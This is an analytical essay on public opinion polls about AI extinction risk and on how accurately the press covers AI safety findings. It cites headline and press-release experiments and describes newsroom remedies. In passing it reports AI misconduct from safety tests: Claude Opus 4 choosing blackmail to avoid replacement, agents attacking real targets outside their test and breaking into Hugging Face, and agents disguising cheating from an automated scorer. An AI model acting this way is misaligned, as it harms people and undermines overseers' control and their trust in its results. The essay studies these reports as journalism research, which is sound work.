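Polls give widely varying estimates of the share of Americans who fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described a poll of 2,064 adults by the research firm Public First for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave the highest figure. The following list shows these results and YouGov's from April.

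| Dates in 2026 | What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May–3 June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
| 31 March–2 April | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% | YouGov |
| 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| Published 30 September | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

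The questions get easier to agree with as the numbers rise, so the first and last rows don't prove that fear nearly tripled in four months. Saying that extinction is likely is a strong claim, whereas a person can be "concerned" about a "potential" threat while thinking it remote. The Public First figure depends heavily on the 26% who chose "moderate", a word that could mean a 2% risk to one person and 40% to another. Another 20% called the risk significant and 17% chose "almost certain". September's news may have raised the last two numbers in the table, but the polls asked different questions, so they can't show by how much.

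YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons on 10 September whether that possibility was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This avoids part of the problem because it asks what people believe, not how they feel. But someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% could both answer "realistic".

Three poll results were easy to confuse because each was 73%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 73% thought it more important for the US to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries. Quinnipiac's 73% was about the threat to human survival. Someone who remembers only that "73% of Americans are worried about AI" could be remembering any of the three.

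People who believe AI is dangerous don't necessarily treat it as a priority. In Jain's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, while only about 2% thought so and did. The claim in Jain's headline that the 25% "don't care" goes too far, since voters may care about more than two issues. But their answers do suggest that many people hold this belief loosely, because someone who was sure of extinction would presumably have put AI in their top two.

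Public First also asked why AI leaders warn of extinction. About half of respondents thought that leaders who give such warnings genuinely believe them. As of mid-September, 26% held the view, popular with columnists, that the warnings are marketing meant to make AI products look more powerful or important.

### Coverage or events?

The post and the coverage in September 2026 reached people all over the country at once, so there is no comparable group of Americans who missed them. This rules out a natural experiment, in which some accident exposes one group of people to something and leaves a similar group unexposed. The 31% who didn't say they had followed the slowdown news are a poor substitute for an unexposed group. They probably care less about politics and technology in general, and may have held different views of AI all along.

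Within a week of Coxon's post, company heads were calling for a slower pace and politicians were arguing about what to do, so if worry rose, any of these could be the reason. The August Reuters/Ipsos reading isn't a clean baseline either, because people had already had several weeks to hear about the Hugging Face breach.

A more basic problem is that almost everyone learned about these events from the media, since only people at a few companies saw the breach or read the agents' messages first-hand. Pollsters therefore had no American public to sample that knew about the events but hadn't seen the coverage. Judging the press requires knowing whether people would have reacted differently to more careful reports of the same events, which can't be learned from a poll taken after the actual coverage.

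A rise in worry about AI doesn't show that reporters misled anyone. A sensible person might well become more concerned after reading an accurate article about the heads of competing companies jointly asking for a slowdown. A critic who thinks the danger is imaginary will count the same change as harm done by the press, and the polls can't show which of them is right.

Better polling could give a clearer estimate of the story's effect. If Annenberg interviewed its panel again, it could compare each person's answer with their July answer to account for differences that existed before the story broke. A researcher could also ask which newscast people watched on 14 September, since the networks treated the story differently. People choose their newscasts, though, so even that would leave some doubt about whether the coverage caused any difference in their answers.

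### Experiments with headlines

Researchers can get around the problem by randomly assigning what people read. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three such experiments in PNAS, under the title *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as discrimination and misinformation. Kayser-Bril's argument about extinction warnings is one version of this complaint.

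Hoes and Gilardi's experiments involved about 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about harm AI was already doing, and others read about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how concerned they were about different dangers. Because the researchers had assigned the headlines at random, the groups differed only by chance in everything else, including their politics and how much they already knew.

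The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it without reducing their concern about present harms, which worried every group considerably more. So, at least for individual readers, worrying more about one danger from AI doesn't seem to mean worrying less about another.

In YouGov's polls, most of Americans' worries about AI rose together between March and June 2025. The share concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43%. The share very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the shares very concerned about dependence on technology and loss of human creativity each rose by five points. Jobs were an exception, with only 31% of workers expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, down from 48% in August 2024.

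The experiments only partly address the original complaint. People in a survey read the headline they are given and answer straight away, whereas people at home scroll past most headlines and have weeks to forget the ones they read. The critics were also at least partly complaining about institutions. An editor with room for one AI story, or a legislator with time for one hearing, has to choose between extinction and discrimination, even if ordinary readers can keep both in mind. Hoes and Gilardi's results are of little use for understanding that choice. To study it, someone would have to compare what newspapers covered and what legislatures scheduled before and after extinction became a big story.

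The headlines did change people's concern, so the result also gives some support to the exaggeration hypothesis, because an outlet that chose more alarming headlines could make its readers more alarmed. Whether that would make their beliefs less accurate depends on what they believed before and what the evidence supports, and asking people how concerned they are doesn't measure either.

### What people know about AI

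Unusually, Rutgers researchers tested what people know about AI as well as asking how they feel about it. They surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The participants had volunteered for online surveys, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the population. 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Participants then judged whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, and got an average of 48% right.

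Participants scored 48%, about what someone would expect to get by guessing every answer. If they were allowed to say they weren't sure, that score is a bit better than it looks, but it still isn't good. Daily users did no better, at 49%, although 82% of them thought they understood the basics. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that using AI seems to increase people's confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge".

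In the YouGov survey that MarketingProfs reported in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about human extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. The Rutgers results suggest that claiming to know a lot may reflect confidence more than knowledge, so this gap doesn't necessarily show that learning about AI makes people more worried. In YouGov's survey of early 2026, people who had worked in the technology industry, who might be expected to know more, were only slightly more likely than others to fear that technology would end humanity (43% to 41%).

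Many people also misunderstand how chatbots work. In a 2025 poll by the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, 45% thought that a chatbot looks up an exact answer in a database, and another 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten answers. These mistakes affect how people interpret safety news. A reader who thinks the answers are scripted will assume that someone at Anthropic wrote the blackmail threat. A reader who thinks they come from a database can't explain why the model threatened the engineer in 84% of runs but not in the rest.

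Beliefs about what AI can do are just as uneven. In April 2026, YouGov asked people how AI compares with professionals at various tasks. At creating software, 34% thought AI was better and 24% worse. At driving, 14% thought it was better and 54% worse. Most of them evidently hadn't heard about Waymo's favourable crash figures, although Waymo was comparing its cars with ordinary drivers, not professional ones.

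People didn't expect much to change, either. In the poll, 26% thought AI was better than professionals at scientific research, and only 28% thought it would be better in ten years. The extinction argument that worries alignment researchers depends on AI becoming far more capable than people, including at science. Yet 54% thought AI either was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. Some respondents may never have connected the two questions. The 45% who were concerned about extinction can't all have followed the researchers' reasoning.

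AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public is, but that difference doesn't show that the public is misinformed. In 2024 Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 other adults in the US. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts know far more about how the technology works, but many of them build it for a living, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an authority on how it will affect employment.

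None of these surveys measures what people know about AI safety research. Rutgers' 12 statements were about AI in general, and the other questions were about concern, hopes or policy. A researcher could easily test this knowledge by showing people a news report about the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test and asking whether the engineer was a real person, whether the model had other options, and whether the 84% refers to ordinary conversations. Comparing their answers with Anthropic's description would identify readers who think Claude blackmails most of its users, as well as those who think Anthropic made up the result for publicity. Giving the same test to people who had read different versions of the report would show which mistakes came from the reporting.

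## What makes coverage more accurate

Press releases are a good place to test remedies because researchers can change the wording of some at random and compare the resulting news stories. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of this kind, in which nine UK press offices sent the researchers 312 releases about health research just before publication. For some releases, the researchers suggested a headline and main claim that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may" or "linked to" where a study had found only a correlation. For others, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the research could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got only a synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse the changes. Coders who didn't know which suggestions each release had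 received then examined 2,257 news stories.

| What coders found in the news | Team suggested it | Team didn't suggest it | Final release had it | Final release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Story stated whether the study could show a cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | Under 1% |

The two "suggested" columns report the randomised experiment, which found little effect. Only the difference in headlines was statistically significant, and it came from the releases that received both suggestions. Adams and colleagues attributed the weak result to improvements the press offices had made on their own. Even without a suggestion, 70% of headlines and 82% of main claims in the final releases matched the evidence, so reporters in both groups received much the same material.

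The last two columns compare what reporters actually received. The gaps are large, but the comparison isn't randomised, and a release with careful wording may differ in other ways from one without it.

Reporters covered 55% of the releases whether or not the team had suggested more careful claims. Given the paper's margin of error, the true figure for the group that received suggestions could be between about 46% and 61%. The two groups of releases were also very similar, so equal coverage is only weak evidence that careful claims don't reduce coverage. Releases that ended up with a caveat got more coverage than those without (66% against 52%), but this comparison wasn't randomised.

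*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found, as the 2014 study did, that exaggerated press releases did not consistently get more coverage. Releases with exaggerated advice were covered less often than those without it (34% versus 53%). Releases with exaggerated claims about causes were covered more often (66% versus 49%), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

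Careful wording takes a researcher or press officer a few minutes per release, but it conflicts with the belief that drama attracts reporters and, in a company, with the wish to sell something. Press offices accepted 60% of the suggested changes to main claims and 59% of the suggested statements about cause, but only 41% of the changes to headlines. All nine offices in the trial belonged to journals, universities or research funders that had agreed to take part. An AI company's press office might reject such changes more often, and nobody seems to have run a similar trial on AI news.

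### Rewriting one sentence

In the trial, four out of five stories dropped the caveat even when the release had one, while about two-thirds kept a main claim that matched the evidence. Stories are therefore probably more likely to keep a limit that is part of the main claim than one in its own sentence. The press officers interviewed for *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* cared that a release contained caveats, but not necessarily where, though journalists have pointed out that few people read a whole article.

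Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that reporters widely reported the first paragraph of an official statement, about the power of AI, but ignored the last, about basic cyber hygiene.

Researchers can help make coverage more accurate by saying in their summaries how often a behaviour occurred and whether it succeeded. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone after outside targets. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) opens by stating that during a routine evaluation the agents "took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". This is accurate, but it makes the finding sound bigger than it was because it omits how often this happened and whether the agents succeeded. A reader could easily assume that most of the agents did it and that somebody got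 hurt.

The missing facts were all public. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, a post on his security blog, quoted the rate, which was 10 of 122 runs. Willison quoted AISI's technical paper, according to which the attempts failed and, to the best of the institute's knowledge, did no real-world harm. All of that fits in 36 words:

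> In cyber tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, but the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

The same order of setting, rate and limit works for the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test, this time in 30 words:

In a fictional scenario where its only options were blackmail or accepting replacement, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs, but it strongly favoured ethical options when they were available.

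Both sentences leave something out. The AISI rate combines several models, and 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so that model's own rate was probably well above 8%. A second sentence should say so. The rewrite also omits the deception, which Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* mentioned in its headline.

That headline, which continued "this time with a heap of deception", was 12 words long. "AI agents acted without permission in 10 of 122 UK security tests" is also 12 words. A journalist would find this headline easier to write from the rewritten sentence than from AISI's original, which contained no number to use.

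### Checklists and guides for reporters

The best-known checklist for reporters is *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022), by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan. It sorts common mistakes into four groups: misleading comparisons with people, exaggerated claims, company sources treated as neutral, and limitations left out. They drew on more than 50 stories from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, according to their introduction to the list, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*.

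They found 19 problems in their longest example, a 2019 New York Times feature on Bakpax, a tool for marking homework. The reporter had relied almost entirely on company spokespeople and repeated phrases from the company's publicity. The article described the software as teaching itself to score, but it only compared students' answers with correct ones that somebody had typed in.

Several of the pitfalls apply directly to AI safety research. One is printing a performance figure without its conditions, as Bloomberg did with a crime-prediction program's "90% accuracy". Another is leaving the main limitation until the end, as CNN did when it reported that AI might diagnose disease as well as specialists do. The article ended with an expert's view that the real story was how badly researchers test such systems.

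All 18 pitfalls in the checklist concern hype or excuses for developers, so a reporter could avoid every one and still wrongly dismiss a real danger. The warning against "attributing agency to AI" is also out of date. Kapoor and Narayanan objected to descriptions of AI systems acting without human supervision, which in 2022 were usually exaggerated. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the most important fact was that nobody had told them to, and a reporter who followed the advice literally would have left it out.

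A few weeks after that breach, a columnist for Fortune (2026) argued that words like "rogue" and "escape" suit AI companies because they draw attention away from the people responsible. A reporter can avoid this by describing what the agents did and naming who set up the test and removed the safeguards.

Other guides suggest questions for reporters to ask. Garance Burke, who wrote the Associated Press's guidance on covering AI, told the Reuters Institute that reporters should ask how well a tool works, who makes money from it and whom it may harm, and shouldn't assume that the technology is too difficult for them. The investigative reporter Hilke Schellmann, the data journalist Ari Sen and Kapoor gave similar advice in the Pulitzer Center's *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence*. Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher they interviewed, complained that reporters "tend to just pick whatever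 the author or the model producer has said", according to Princeton CITP. These questions are better suited to covering products than safety tests, where a reporter also needs to know the scenario, the rate and a baseline.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit* estimates that its checklist of 18 pitfalls takes under 30 minutes to use, but that is a long time for a reporter who has to publish when an embargo ends. The checklist has also reached journalism teaching through the handbook *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, which reprints it. Nobody seems to have tested whether reporters who use it write more accurate stories.

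### Specialists, follow-ups and panels

A specialist reporter can do the job of a checklist but costs more. Someone who has read ten system cards will look for the test conditions without a reminder and know which outside researchers to call. But the outlet has to pay a salary while newsrooms are cutting jobs, and it gets fewer stories when a reporter spends two days checking one. Specialists can also come to depend on companies for access. The belief that they make coverage more accurate is based mostly on common sense, and even NPR's AI team needed several days to grasp how serious the Hugging Face breach was.

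Training general reporters costs less. At a 2023 conference, Kapoor briefed science writers on data leakage, according to CASW's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI*. Data leakage occurs when information from a model's test gets into its training data, which inflates its score. A reporter who knows about leakage can ask whether it might explain a record score.

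An outlet can also make up for a thin first story by publishing an explanatory one while people are still interested. The day after Jacob Coxon's thread, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained that for the extinction warnings to come true, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. It reported that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* had found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. It also printed Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% alongside his remark that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

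Most of the breaking news coverage lacked that kind of context. But the article also described recent AI agents as acting "maliciously", though METR's investigators had found little reason to think they were.

*What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026), published by NPR a week after the thread, discusses whether and how AI could wipe out humanity in about 1,300 words. The television networks had led with AI the night before. Follow-ups go against the preference for new stories, so they are easiest to justify when an event has revived the audience's interest.

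Some outlets ask a panel of experts instead. In November 2026, WIRED published an AI safety guide with specialists in computer security, biotechnology, economics and education. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian report on the guide, the specialists' main worries differed.

| Expert | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now Institute | Unreliable AI in nuclear operations |
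| Steph Guerra, RAND Corporation | Help with developing dangerous pathogens |
| Sayash Kapoor | A temporary advantage for hackers over defenders |
| Yoshua Bengio | Concentration of power |
| Natalie Foster, Economic Security Project | The effect of automation on workers |

A panel like this shows readers that "AI risk" covers several problems that call for different evidence. Khlaaf also said that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. Mediafax then promised "the real dangers" of AI in its headline, which could lead readers to think the experts had ruled out other dangers. Most of the experts had instead agreed that safeguards were not keeping up with the technology.

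Small panels of experts are a poor guide to how opinion in a field divides. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gave five experts' answers to that question. Editors don't pick experts at random, but even if they did, a panel of five from an evenly split field would come out 4–1 or 5–0 in 37.5% of cases (12 of the 32 possible arrangements), and readers would think they had seen a consensus.

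Surveys give a better idea than panels of how common a view is. Karanam, of University College London, reported on a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most, and found that their answers were very different from the extinction warnings in the headlines. But someone who worries most about misinformation may still put the chance of extinction at 5%, so the survey doesn't show how many researchers take extinction seriously. An editor could print the numbers from such a survey alongside the reasons given in a panel.

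### Science media centres

A science media centre is a press office for science in general. When a technical story breaks, its staff collect comments from researchers and send them to reporters, who can quote them without having to phone anyone. This helps counter the advantage that companies gain by answering reporters quickly. The centre needs permanent staff and researchers willing to interrupt their work.

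The Australian centre did this for the Hugging Face breach. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) gave reporters outside views that the company's post lacked. It included comments from at least 17 experts, nearly all with a note on conflicts of interest. Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, blamed weak safeguards and warned that "going rogue" suggests the AI has a mind or motive of its own. Vanessa Teague, a cybersecurity researcher, noted that OpenAI had neither apologised nor offered to pay for the damage.

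Quick comments can also be wrong, because the experts know little more than the reporters do. Michael Noetel, a psychologist who disclosed that he chairs Effective Altruism Australia, said that the model "made no effort to hide what it was doing". A month later, the investigators reported that some agents had tried to make their cheating look legitimate to the automated scorer. The centre also wrote in its introduction that OpenAI had revealed an agent "went rogue", words the company had not used. Reporters received that phrase in the same document as the experts' objections to it.

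Critics argue that science media centres steer coverage, because whoever chooses the experts decides which views are easy to quote. The Australian comments don't look like an attempt to promote one view. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, called OpenAI's wording "unnecessarily alarmist", while Noetel thought the incident should worry people and that nobody knew how to fix the underlying problem.

The experts included specialists in law, psychology and digital health, and nearly all worked in Australia, so a reporter who relied only on their comments would probably not have heard from anyone who tests such agents for a living. Comparing stories that use a centre's quotes with stories that don't also isn't enough to show whether the centre improves accuracy, because careful reporters may be more likely to use the quotes. A fair test would randomly assign which newsrooms got the comments first.

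Fiona Fox, the director of the UK centre, also recommended to the Leveson Inquiry, a public inquiry into the British press, that "quotation marks should not be used to dress up overstatement". The rule would have improved several headlines about AI. Newspapers could adopt it at no cost, but they would lose an easy way to print a dramatic claim without vouching for it.

### Do fellowships change what reporters write?

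Journalism fellowships produce more than individual stories. For example, the guide by Schellmann, Sen and Kapoor was partly the work of two Pulitzer Center AI fellows. But nobody seems to have measured whether fellowships make a reporter's work more accurate. Fellows' published stories can't show this, because the programmes choose promising people who might have done well anyway.

To test whether training makes journalists' coverage more accurate, a funder with more good applicants than places could draw lots among those who narrowly qualify. Coders who didn't know who had won a place could then compare both groups' stories with the research they covered. The funder would have to publish the result even if the training made no difference, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

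Instruction alone may not be enough, since a fellow who has learned what a baseline is may still forget to ask for one on deadline. *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* describes a strong human tendency to see a cause wherever two things go together, and suggests that extensive training in scientific methods may matter less than recognising that tendency. It recommends that scientists and the media give readers more help instead of leaving them to correct the mistake themselves.

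### Careful or early?

All these remedies assume that accuracy is worth some delay or loss of audience. A safety researcher who expects disaster might disagree. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. If the title is right, a warning that waits for conclusive evidence will come too late to be useful.

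Reporters can also wait too long to cover a danger because other stories seem more urgent. In an article republished by The Star as *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a New York Times journalist recalled Nate Soares saying in May that he was baffled that so few reporters were writing about the danger. The journalist didn't write about it either, because unemployment and the politics of data centres seemed more pressing. The Hugging Face breach happened two months later.

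Others think loud warnings do harm. Gulf News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that members of the UN's scientific panel on AI criticised apocalyptic language at an event during the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer would benefit from a calmer public.

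Bengio's objection is harder to dismiss because he has signed extinction warnings himself and wants AI development to slow down. He pointed out that people who disagree can shout just as loudly. He wanted people to separate what scientists know about the risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

Careful wording can resolve much of the conflict between speed and accuracy without delaying publication. The 36-word sentence about AISI's test could have gone out on the same day as the original. A warning that rests on judgement can also be worded carefully and published early, without waiting for proof. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) advised writers to keep Coxon's word "could", to say exactly which event they mean, and to treat a date as a further claim that needs its own evidence. Predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is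 different from predicting that someone will deploy them, that safeguards will fail and that everyone will die by then. Forecasters should also say what would change their forecast.

The remaining conflict is between accuracy and reach. Suppose a rough version of a story reaches a million people and 30% of them, or 300,000, come away with an accurate idea of the finding. A careful version that loses 10% of that audience, about the largest loss in the headline experiments, accurately informs more people if over a third of its 900,000 readers understand it. Going from 30% to just over 33% is a small improvement to expect from clearer writing. But someone who mainly wants people to know that there is a danger will count everyone who hears the warning, and the rough version reaches 100,000 more people.
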